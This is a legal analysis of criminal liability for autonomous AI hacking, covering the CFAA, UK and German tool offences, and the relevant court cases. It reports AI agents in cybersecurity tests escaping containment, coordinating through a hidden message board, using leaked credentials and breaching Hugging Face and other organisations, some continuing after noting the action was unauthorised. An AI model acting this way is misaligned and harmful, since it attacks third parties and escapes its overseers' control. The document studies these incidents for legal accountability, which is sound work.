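In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a piece of vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden answer. The models got out of the test environment, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the AI evaluator METR counted about 700 agents that carried out the attack and more than 1,200 that used an unapproved message board to coordinate.

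The staff had asked for hacking, but only of the targets in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that no human directed the attack, and no published evidence contradicts this.

But the staff had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards so the test would measure their full ability. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models refused fewer hacking requests than its products do, and that the usual deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". In many training runs and most internal coding work, the company already monitored what its models wrote while reasoning, but it did not do so in these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise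 infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These comparisons show what the company could have prevented, but they are weaker evidence of what anyone knew in July because OpenAI made them afterwards.

### What OpenAI had already noticed

The earlier warnings are more damaging. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the message board to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service. By May 26 some agents had accessed the internet against the rules, and around then an internal team noticed both this and the notes. Agents had also used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no link between that activity and the July attack.

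On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was probing the internal network and using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

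According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know that the message board existed or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On July 20, after another internal alert, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models and told Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21. The day before, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A prosecutor would want to know when OpenAI's staff learned of that escape, which could have been well before they announced it.

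The agents also wrote about whether they had permission. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, and called this "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that its task covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and stopped, but it resumed after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few refused to join in.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real systems in six of them. These six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organization. In each incident, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden answer. Claude was told that the network was a simulation and that Claude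 had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The instructions set no limits on where to look.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, Claude eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and one of them belonged to a security company whose credentials Claude then used. Claude had written that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay", but it concluded that it was in a simulation. In the third incident,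 a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

As at OpenAI, the models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products, though they kept their safety training. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all hacking tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 but had still not reached one of them when it published its findings on July 30. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

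Anthropic's staff do not appear to have had the kind of warnings that OpenAI's staff had. They believed there was no internet connection, and Anthropic accepts that it could have discovered the mistake by checking the network properly and reading the logs. This looks like carelessness, which may matter in a civil suit but is not enough for any of the hacking offences.

Meta also reported that one of its models had intruded into another company, which it blamed on a misconfiguration during testing, and Google has made a similar disclosure, according to the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI's agents also accessed an Australian government health website, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). At a Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley listed the Australian government,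 the US Commerce and Education Departments, and the Securities and Exchange Commission as recent targets, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The degree of fault in these cases depends on what the staff had instructed and what they already knew.

### Whether an agent's intent counts as its company's

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators at that hearing to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession. Johnson quotes the remark at the start of his survey of legal opinion.

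Ohm's remark correctly describes what would happen to human hackers. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. An employee who wrote that an attack was arguably unauthorized and then carried it out could make the employer guilty too.

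The substitution does not work legally, because the rule attributes one person's guilty mind to another and an AI agent is not a person. Ohm seems to accept this, as 葉 reports him saying that existing law is hard to apply to hacking by agents when no human intended a crime. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent does something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intent to the company. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit treated an AI assistant as a tool. If OpenAI's agents are also tools, it is easier to conclude that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's computers, but the intent must still come from a human.

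No one at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have intended the unauthorized access. The staff wanted their models to break into test machines, which they were entitled to attack. Similarly, a locksmith who is hired to test one apartment's lock but sent to the wrong door intends to open a door, not to burgle the neighbors. A person who makes the same mistake with a computer doesn't know that the access is unauthorized, as section 1 of the British statute requires for an offense.

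### Knowledge and willful blindness

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known that its agents might behave this way. After several incidents, he would treat another as at least "knowing".

Kajunju's argument stretches the word "knowledge" too far. It shows that companies know what their agents are capable of, but a company can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a particular agent will do so at a particular time. Repeated incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. Even if the companies had knowledge in Kajunju's sense, section 1030(a)(2) requires intent.

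If an employee saw an agent inside Hugging Face and left it running, the employee would from then on be choosing to continue an intrusion while knowing the facts that made it unauthorized. OpenAI has published nothing that shows this happened. The June 27 alert concerned OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI was both the operator and the victim. The agents' use of other people's Hugging Face credentials in May is more serious, and an investigator would want to know whether anybody noticed it before July.

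A defendant cannot escape a knowledge requirement by avoiding the truth. Under the Supreme Court's test for *willful blindness*, from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) argues that the doctrine could become important when an organization deploys capable agents and avoids asking how they complete their tasks.

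On the published facts, OpenAI's lack of monitors doesn't amount to willful blindness. Its staff left safeguards off to measure what the models could do, and they investigated when alerts came in. A company that stopped monitoring its tests because the records might later incriminate it would come much closer. Even then, a court would have to decide whether willful blindness, which can substitute for knowledge, can also satisfy a requirement of intent.

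### Recklessness

The case for prosecution is strongest on recklessness. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company may have recklessly disregarded a known risk if it tasks a highly capable model with exploiting vulnerabilities, deliberately disables safeguards and leaves some connection to outside networks. They wrote on August 3, before OpenAI published its technical report. The report strengthens their argument because it shows that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, if it wanted to make an example of one.

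OpenAI would reply that it had closed every route it knew about before restarting the tests, and that the agents then used a new one. Its best defense may be that the people who restarted the tests did not understand what the other teams had seen. Recklessness depends on awareness of the risk, so a jury would need to hear what those people had learned by July 7. The charge of recklessness is much weaker against Anthropic, because its staff did not know about the connection that created the risk.

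But proving recklessness would satisfy only half of section 1030(a)(5)(B). The defendant must also have intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. Cohen and colleagues quote this requirement but don't explain how a company that expected its models to stay contained would meet it. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI intentionally launched the agents and that the access followed. That argument would change "intentionally accesses" into "intentionally does something that leads to access", which would make people who stumble into a system guilty, a result Congress was trying to prevent in 1986. Section 3 of the British statute similarly requires the person to know that the act is unauthorized before recklessness about the harm becomes relevant.

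The prosecutor would also have to prove damage. Copying data may not impair it, but the agents at Hugging Face also created new workloads on its servers and modified a private code repository, which might count as impairing a system's integrity.

### Innocent agents and pooled knowledge

Criminal law has long punished people who commit crimes through others. Someone who tricks a courier into carrying drugs is as guilty as if they had carried the drugs themselves, and lawyers call the courier an *innocent agent*. A federal statute, section 2(b) of title 18, punishes anyone who willfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the one causing it did it directly.

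An AI agent can resemble the courier. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 deceived it in much the same way. A court could convict them without relying on innocent agency, because a person who uses a tool is already the one who acts, but either theory leads to the same result.

The doctrine fails in an undirected intrusion because it relies on the guilt of the person behind the agent. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the company gave Claude false information, as a drug smuggler might give a courier, but the company believed the information too. Some of the agents at OpenAI were not innocent in the ordinary sense, since they wrote that the attack was probably outside their permission, but nobody had willfully caused them to carry it out.

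A prosecutor might instead try to establish a guilty mind by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up different employees' knowledge, so that a bank could not escape its reporting duties by dividing information among them. This approach seems to fit OpenAI's history. One team knew in May that agents were communicating and getting onto the internet, the on-call responders knew in June that an ExploitGym run was attacking the internal network, and the July 5 responders knew that agents had taken control of a service. Added together, what they knew comes close to knowledge that the tests were unsafe to restart.

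Even so, pooling what several people knew shows only knowledge of a risk. That could support a finding of recklessness about damage, but it does not establish an intention that none of them had. Courts have also been wary of extending the idea of pooled knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International*, a 2010 case about false claims against the government, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let pooled knowledge prove that a company acted knowingly. English law has traditionally been narrower still, looking for a guilty mind in a person senior enough to represent the company.

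### Charges and inquiries

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look at a CFAA charge under the present statute. Raj called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the intrusions. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the law could develop in several directions, according to Tucker. Bailey and Raj have the better reading of the statute, because the lawyers who see a possible case have good arguments that the companies were at fault but have not shown that anyone intended the access.

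The government's statements also focus mostly on people who intend to commit crimes. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Alston & Bird notes that the order creates no new crime, and its wording best fits a person who deliberately uses an agent to break in. In September, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised more broadly to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, which is not limited to people who build or use AI for that purpose.

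Tucker reported that the FBI had announced no investigation as of September 24, though Hawley had opened a congressional one. According to Mills, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry on September 30 into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's agents. No criminal charges had followed by October 13.

### When a person directs the agent

None of these difficulties would help the operators of the Claude Code espionage campaign. They chose the targets, approved the important steps and lied to the model about having permission, which is good evidence that they knew they had none. Alston & Bird treats an agent in this situation as the instrument of the person who set the objective, and expects the usual CFAA analysis to apply. The model chose most of the individual commands, but this makes little difference because a person can intend to break into a network without planning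 each command.

Prompt-only malware is similar, because the prompts can serve as evidence of intent. LameHug's asked for documents from a victim's folders.

Cases are harder when the instructions are vague. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a competitor's prices "by any means", and the agent breaks into the competitor's database. Alston & Bird suggests that courts may ask whether unauthorized access was a foreseeable consequence of the instruction, given what the user knew about the agent. Foreseeability alone is too weak a test for intent, because a reasonable person can foresee things that the defendant did not want or even think of. But it can be evidence of intent. If the user knew that the prices were behind a password and had watched the agent break in before, a jury could infer that the user wanted it to do so again.

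A customer who runs a security-testing agent on their own network is normally not guilty of hacking if the agent strays into a supplier's systems, because they intended to test only their own network. This defense is weaker if the customer sees it happen and lets the agent continue, or had ignored earlier warnings. A customer who falsely claims to own the target does not have this defense.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

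Congress could remove the requirement of human intent, at least for some defendants. On September 30, a subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). At about the same time, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make AI agent operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the CFAA and, according to 葉, let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general act against both operators and developers. Murphy said that executives could face prison.

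The part on developers, which is easier to understand, would make a developer liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet the knowledge requirement, because their tests were meant to measure that capability. So would nearly any company with a frontier model. Liability would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a jury could compare OpenAI's restart on July 7 with what a careful laboratory would have done. This is close to a negligence standard, which is common in civil law but a severe basis for a prison sentence.

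Accounts of the bill differ on what an operator must know to be liable. In Mills's summary, an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. In 葉's, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause it. The OpenAI staff who ran the tests could be liable under Mills's account, since they knew they were running agents, but probably not under 葉's, because they did not expect an attack on anyone outside.

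In both versions, "recklessly" describes the agent, and criminal courts have never had to decide whether software is reckless. A court might look at the agent's written reasoning. The OpenAI agent noted that its attack was arguably unauthorized and risky, then continued, which closely matches the textbook definition of recklessness. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and that mistake might let its operator escape liability. It would be odd for a company's guilt to depend on how candidly its software records its reasoning, and developers would have a reason to prefer models that record less. Congress could avoid this by requiring that the *operator* be reckless about the risk of a break-in, a mental element that no existing offence in the table contains.

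Bailey objects more broadly to rewriting the statute for agents. He told Johnson that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral, and that it is unclear whether an amendment would help. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, thinks Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. The bill also faces political resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new rules sets him against much of his own party and the White House. The administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

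## Tools made for crime: when a program without attack code counts

A tool offence lets the police act against a person who makes, sells or obtains something meant for hacking before a break-in happens. This matters because many malware authors sell their programs and leave the break-ins to their customers. But a court then has to decide whether the thing was meant for hacking, and attack code used to be the best evidence of that.

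### How the statutes differ

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), covers a device, "including a computer program", that is "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. It applies to anyone who produces, sells, imports, distributes or otherwise makes available such a device without right, intending that someone use it for one of those offences. It also covers possession with the same intent. States may opt out of most of the article.

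A prosecutor therefore has to prove what the device was designed or adapted for, as well as what the defendant intended. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters argued at length about which devices to cover. They thought that a rule limited to devices designed exclusively for crime would be nearly impossible to enforce, while a rule for all devices would make guilt depend entirely on the defendant's intent. They compromised on devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offence, and expected this to exclude most dual-use tools, which have both lawful and criminal uses. For passwords and access codes, the article requires only the intent, because nobody designs a password for crime.

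Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40, *Tools used for committing offences*, keeps both requirements for programs but does not cover possession and lets member states exempt minor cases. Article 11 of the United Nations convention on cybercrime closely follows the Budapest wording. The General Assembly adopted that convention on December 24, 2024 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025), and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect ninety days after the fortieth state ratifies it.

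British law does not require the tool itself to have a criminal purpose. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, *Computer misuse offences*, applies to any "article", which includes "any program or data held in electronic form". A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying an article with the intention that it be used for hacking, or by obtaining one for that purpose. Supplying an article is also an offence if the supplier believes it is *likely* to be used for hacking, even if they do not want it to be.

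Section 202c of the German Criminal Code covers people who prepare certain data offences by making, obtaining, selling or passing on computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was one year when the section took effect in 2007 and is now two years, according to lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*.

| Law | What the thing must be | What the person must intend or believe |
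|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6; EU directive, Article 7; UN convention, Article 11 | A device or program designed or adapted primarily for a computer offence | Intent that someone use it for such an offence |
| UK section 3A, making, supplying or obtaining | Any article, including data | Intent that someone use it for hacking, or, when obtaining it, a view to supplying it for that use |
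| UK section 3A, supplying only | Any article, including data | Belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking |
| German section 202c | A computer program whose purpose is a data offence | Probably enough to expect criminal use and accept it |

Jisc, which runs the British universities' computer network, criticized both approaches in *EU considers hacking tools offences* (2012), while EU lawmakers were working on the directive. The British supply offence does not require criminal intent, and Jisc reported that at least one website listing tools for security teams had left the UK as a result. The European wording depends on what the original designer intended, which could protect people who attack others with legitimate tools. Jisc's example was ping, a basic utility for checking whether a machine is online. The spies who used Claude Code are a better example, since most of their tools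 were legitimate.

### The German decision on security tools

Three people asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to review section 202c. One managed a company that ran penetration tests. His staff used ordinary analysis tools, but also programs from anonymous hacker forums whose authors had probably written them for break-ins. Another, a computer science professor in Berlin, gave his students tools such as nmap, which maps the machines on a network, and posted them on his website for anyone to download. He had heard that a few students misused them. The third used Linux and worried that simply installing nmap was a crime.

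In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht refused to take up the complaints because it found that none of the three complainants was at risk of prosecution under the section. In reaching that result, it read the section as covering a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing one of the listed offences. That intention must be outwardly visible, either in the program itself or in sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for hacking, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The judges relied on the ordinary meaning of "purpose", on what the legislature had said, and on the constitutional rule against stretching a criminal statute beyond its words.

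This protected the professor and the Linux user, who had shown only that their tools could be misused. The manager's forum programs probably had a criminal purpose, but he was still protected because he obtained them for tests his clients had agreed to and so was not preparing a crime. The court suggested that he keep thorough records of his procedures and his clients' permission.

Most German commentators think section 202c requires only that a person expects criminal use and accepts it. On that view, the judges warned, a tester with lawful aims could still be guilty for posting a criminal program on the open internet, where they cannot know who will download it. The professor had posted nmap this way, but because nmap was not a criminal program, the court did not have to decide whether he accepted his students' misuse.

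The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that no program has a definite purpose, because purpose depends on the situation in which somebody uses it. A learned society for computer science argued much the same. The court's test is a reasonable answer to this argument for a virus, whose author usually had one purpose in mind, but the argument is much stronger for a general-purpose agent.

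### Protection for authorized testing

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention expressly excludes liability for people whose purpose is not criminal, such as those doing "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The Council of Europe explains that companies may build "cracking-devices" to test their own products. The EU article has no such clause, but testers with permission do not act "without right" and have no criminal intention.

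Section 3A has no exception for testing either. A tester with the owner's permission does not need one, because authorized access is not a hacking offence and the tester does not intend to commit one. Suppliers are more exposed because they may believe that some customers will not have permission. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, stresses that mere suspicion is not belief. Under this guidance, prosecutors should consider what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. A supplier who circulated it to a vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posted it openly. Prosecutors should also ask whether the developer made the article solely for hacking, whether it is on sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully.

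Parliament left the object's purpose out of the offence, but prosecutors consider it under the guidance. This protection is weaker than a statutory one because the guidance influences decisions to prosecute without changing the offence.

### The United States has no general tool offence

The CFAA's closest equivalent to a tool offence is its ban on trafficking in passwords and similar means of access. Berris mentions that Congress might also criminalize trafficking in botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A separate wiretapping statute, section 2512 of title 18, covers devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors used it against Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who had earlier helped write banking malware. He agreed to plead guilty to two counts in the *Marcus Hutchins plea agreement* (2019).

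For most other tools, American prosecutors have to connect the supplier to the customers' crimes. They can charge conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime followed by some step toward it, or aiding and abetting. The U.S. Department of Justice's plea agreement with David Bukoski, who ran a service that flooded websites with traffic for paying customers, sets out the main elements of aiding and abetting. The defendant must have knowingly and intentionally helped with the offence, and must have done so before it was complete, intending to help someone commit it.

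An American who writes a hacking program and shows it to nobody has therefore usually committed no federal crime, whereas in Britain or Germany writing it could be a crime. Classifying the program also matters less under the American approach, because a person can aid a crime with an ordinary tool, such as a ladder used in a burglary.

### NanoCore and LuminosityLink

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Companies use similar programs to fix employees' computers. NanoCore could also steal passwords and secretly turn on a victim's webcam. Huddleston advertised it as a tool for managing remote desktops, according to SecurityWeek, and sold it on HackForums, a website popular with inexperienced hackers.

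After his arrest he argued that he was not responsible for his customers' crimes. Krebs on Security (2017) recounts that he had scolded customers for illegal use and canceled the licenses of some who boasted about it. He also complained of a double standard, since criminals had long misused commercial products such as TeamViewer without the FBI raiding their makers.

The government's best evidence concerned Huddleston's other product, Net Seal, which handled licenses and payments for software sellers. Zachary Shames used it to sell Limitless, a program that secretly records what people type. The indictment alleged that Shames had made at least a thousand payments to him, and that more than 3,000 buyers had used Limitless to break into over 16,000 computers. Prosecutors also cited private chat logs. Allison Nixon, a security researcher who had studied HackForums, told Krebs that Huddleston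 had a strong financial incentive to "play ignorant". His license cancellations were ambiguous, because the same system also stopped customers from copying the software without paying.

In July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017), he admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use. A judge later sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether the other evidence proved his intent. Mark Rumold of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had told Krebs that no precise set of facts separates the lawful sale of such a tool from a criminal conspiracy.

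Colton Grubbs sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, to more than 6,000 customers for $39.99 each and called it a legitimate tool for system administrators. In his plea agreement in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky (2018), he admitted that his marketing emphasized that the program could be installed without notifying anyone, steal passwords and stop antivirus software from removing it. He had also answered customers' questions about controlling victims' computers without detection, and had organized at least nineteen volunteers to support customers, knowing that many of those customers wanted to break into computers. These facts are much stronger evidence of intent than the choice of website, because Grubbs was helping with the intrusions themselves.

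### When a supplier knows that some customers are criminals

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to hold a supplier responsible on the basis of knowledge alone. In one of them, *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun makers for supplying dealers who allegedly sold guns to traffickers. The Court unanimously rejected the suit. Although the case was civil, the Court applied the criminal law of aiding and abetting, which requires a helper to take part in the crime and want it to succeed. Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and did too little about it, but the Court held that this was not enough. It contrasted the case with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company promoted morphine to a small-town doctor and sold him far more than he could lawfully use.

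*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers after music companies had reported them for piracy. The Court ruled for the provider, holding that a company that serves the general public is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intends the infringement, not merely because it knows some customers will infringe. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. "Tailored" is close in meaning to the Budapest Convention's "designed or adapted primarily", though the decision does not govern hacking prosecutions.

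These cases favor AI companies. Anthropic and Google publish reports on how criminals misuse their models, so they cannot deny knowing about the misuse. Under *Smith & Wesson*, that general knowledge does not make them accomplices. A provider that learns of a particular attack and keeps helping the attacker is at greater legal risk, especially if it adapts its service to the attacker's needs, as Grubbs did for his customers.

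In Britain, the same reports could help prove that a company believed hacking was likely. Section 3A does not define "likely", which matters because somebody will almost certainly misuse a model with millions of users, but any given customer is unlikely to. The statute refers to the article that the person supplies, which suggests that a court should consider each supply separately. That reading would protect most developers, but it is harder to apply to open weights, because the developer publishes one set of files for everyone and has no individual customers.

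### A program, an article or just a text

LameHug is a program under any definition, since it contains ordinary code as well as prompts. None of these statutes requires the harmful commands to be in the file. If they did, they wouldn't cover downloaders either. LameHug would also meet the German test, because its disguise as an image generator and its upload of a victim's documents to the attackers' server are outward signs of its developers' intent.

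Someone could sell only LameHug's prompts, as a text file. The Budapest Convention's definition of computer data includes a program "suitable to cause a computer system to perform a function". A prompt could fit that description if the computer system includes a model and software that executes the model's replies. A script is also text that does nothing until another program interprets it, and malicious scripts are widely accepted as programs.

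But the rules of a scripting language fix what a script does, whereas a model may misinterpret a prompt or refuse it. A page of prompts also resembles a page of instructions to a human hacker, which is not a program. A German court would find it especially hard to treat prompts as a program because it is not allowed to extend "computer programs" beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. The Convention's broader word "device" might cover prompts in a country that copied it, though few people would call a paragraph of text a device.

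This problem does not arise in Britain, where an "article" includes data held in electronic form, so a text file counts. The drawback is that hacking tutorials and lists of network addresses count too, and the seller's guilt depends entirely on what they intended or believed.

Prosecutors could also base a case on stolen credentials, which LameHug probably used to reach its model on Hugging Face. Both Article 6 and section 202c cover access codes, regardless of what they were designed for. The prosecutor would have to show that the seller meant the credentials to be used for unauthorized access, which could be access to Hugging Face's own service. In the United States, selling them with intent to defraud could be password trafficking. None of this applies to malware like PromptLock, which needed no such credentials.

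### Reading purpose from prompts and marketing

Prompt-only malware might seem to make purpose easier to prove, because its prompts are in ordinary language. Advertising is often just as plain, and the German court accepted it as evidence of a program's purpose. On this view, even if a seller points to the model's general usefulness, the prompts and advertising show what the program is for.

Defenders use the same prompts as attackers. An administrator investigating a break-in may need the same list of running processes as LameHug's operators, and a penetration tester may copy documents from a client's server to show that a criminal could. If courts treated such prompts as proof of criminal purpose, they would put at legal risk many of the people the testing exceptions are meant to protect.

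People can also lie in prompts, as the spies did when they told Claude they were testing defenses. A prompt that describes the work as an authorized test is therefore weak evidence of what its author believed. Investigators can usually check such a claim, because a real test has a client, a contract and an agreed list of targets.

Prompts are good evidence of purpose when the rest of the program supports the same reading. LameHug's prompts are strong evidence of criminal purpose because the program is also disguised and uses the attackers' server, whereas the same prompts in an administrator's toolkit would show little. HONESTCUE's request looks innocent, so a prosecutor would need evidence from outside the program, such as who received the program and what file it later downloaded. Defenders could still rely on their own lack of criminal intent, although they might have to explain themselves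 to the police first.

### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model is not "designed or adapted primarily" for crime, even if it is very good at hacking. Under the German court's distinction between suitability and purpose, developers may test a model's hacking ability, publish the score and try to improve that ability for defensive work without turning the model into a criminal tool.

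The word "adapted" covers people who change a model later. Someone who trains an open-weights model on stolen data so that it breaks into banks has adapted it for crime, but the original developer has not. The framework that the spies built around Claude Code probably qualifies as well, because they designed it for unauthorized attacks, even though each of its parts had lawful uses.

If the spies had been in Britain, section 3A could have applied even before they built anything, because it is an offence to obtain any article with the intention of hacking. Claude Code is a program that users install, so they obtained an article. It is less clear that a person who uses a model only through a website obtains it, or that the provider supplies it, because the model stays on the provider's machines and the user receives only its answers. The Budapest Convention is broader on this point, because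 it covers "otherwise making available", which according to the Council of Europe includes placing devices online for others to use.

Tool offences add almost nothing in an undirected intrusion. They punish preparation for somebody's crime, and if no human intended the break-in, there may be no crime to prepare for. Even the British offence based on belief has this problem. An entry that no person intends is not a section 1 offence, so a developer who is sure that its agents will sometimes enter other people's computers without permission does not necessarily believe that anyone will commit one.

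### Models tuned and sold for crime

In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual restrictions, as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. A model like this can be a criminal tool even if it can also be used lawfully. The Budapest wording requires only that crime be the tool's primary purpose, and under the German test a court can infer a criminal purpose from advertising. In the United States, a seller who advertised the model for break-ins and helped customers carry them out would be in much the same position as Grubbs.

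The offences listed in Article 6 do not include fraud. A model built to write deceptive emails is covered if the emails are meant to get criminals into computers, but perhaps not if they are meant only to persuade people to send money. For such a model, British prosecutors have a better option in the Fraud Act 2006, which the Crown Prosecution Service points to. Under that Act, making or supplying an article for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum under section 3A.

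The other limit concerns models whose safeguards have been removed but which are not marketed for crime. Hobbyists remove refusals from open-weights models and publish the results, and security researchers want such models because ordinary ones may refuse their requests. Under the German test, removing refusals makes a model more suitable for crime but does not give it a criminal purpose. The publisher would be at greater legal risk in Britain, particularly after reading reports that criminals had adopted the model.

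### Security-testing agents

A security-testing agent raises the opposite problem. Its functions are closer to those of malware than a chatbot's are, but the law protects it because its vendor designs it for attacks that the target system's owner has approved. The vendor's advertising, contracts and checks on customers are evidence of that purpose, so vendors have good reason to verify that customers control the systems they want to attack.

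The group that misused Hexstrike and Strix did not make them criminal tools, because the German court looks at the intent of the people who developed or modified a program. By the same reasoning, the tools' developers could publish them openly, as the professor did with nmap. A vendor who put real malware inside such an agent to make its tests more realistic would run a greater risk. A court might regard the malware as a criminal program in its own right, and the German judges warned against posting such programs for anyone to download.

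Buying malware for tests is also riskier in some countries than in others. The German court allowed testers to obtain it even from dubious forums, but American lawyers are more cautious. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, warn that a company that pays criminals for malicious code could face charges including conspiracy, aiding and abetting, and money laundering, whatever it wanted the code for.

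Raghavan and colleagues also describe an agent that follows an intruder from a company's network onto someone else's computers, which they think could violate the CFAA. But that intrusion does not make the agent a tool made for crime. If a vendor keeps selling the agent after many reports of such intrusions, the product may be badly designed, which is a matter for civil law unless the vendor wants the intrusions to happen.

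## Intrusion software: the export-control definition

A company that lawfully sells hacking tools at home may still need a government license to sell them abroad. That depends first on whether the tools meet a definition written in 2013, when governments were worried about commercial spyware. An AI model that writes attack code on request fits this definition awkwardly.

### How control lists work

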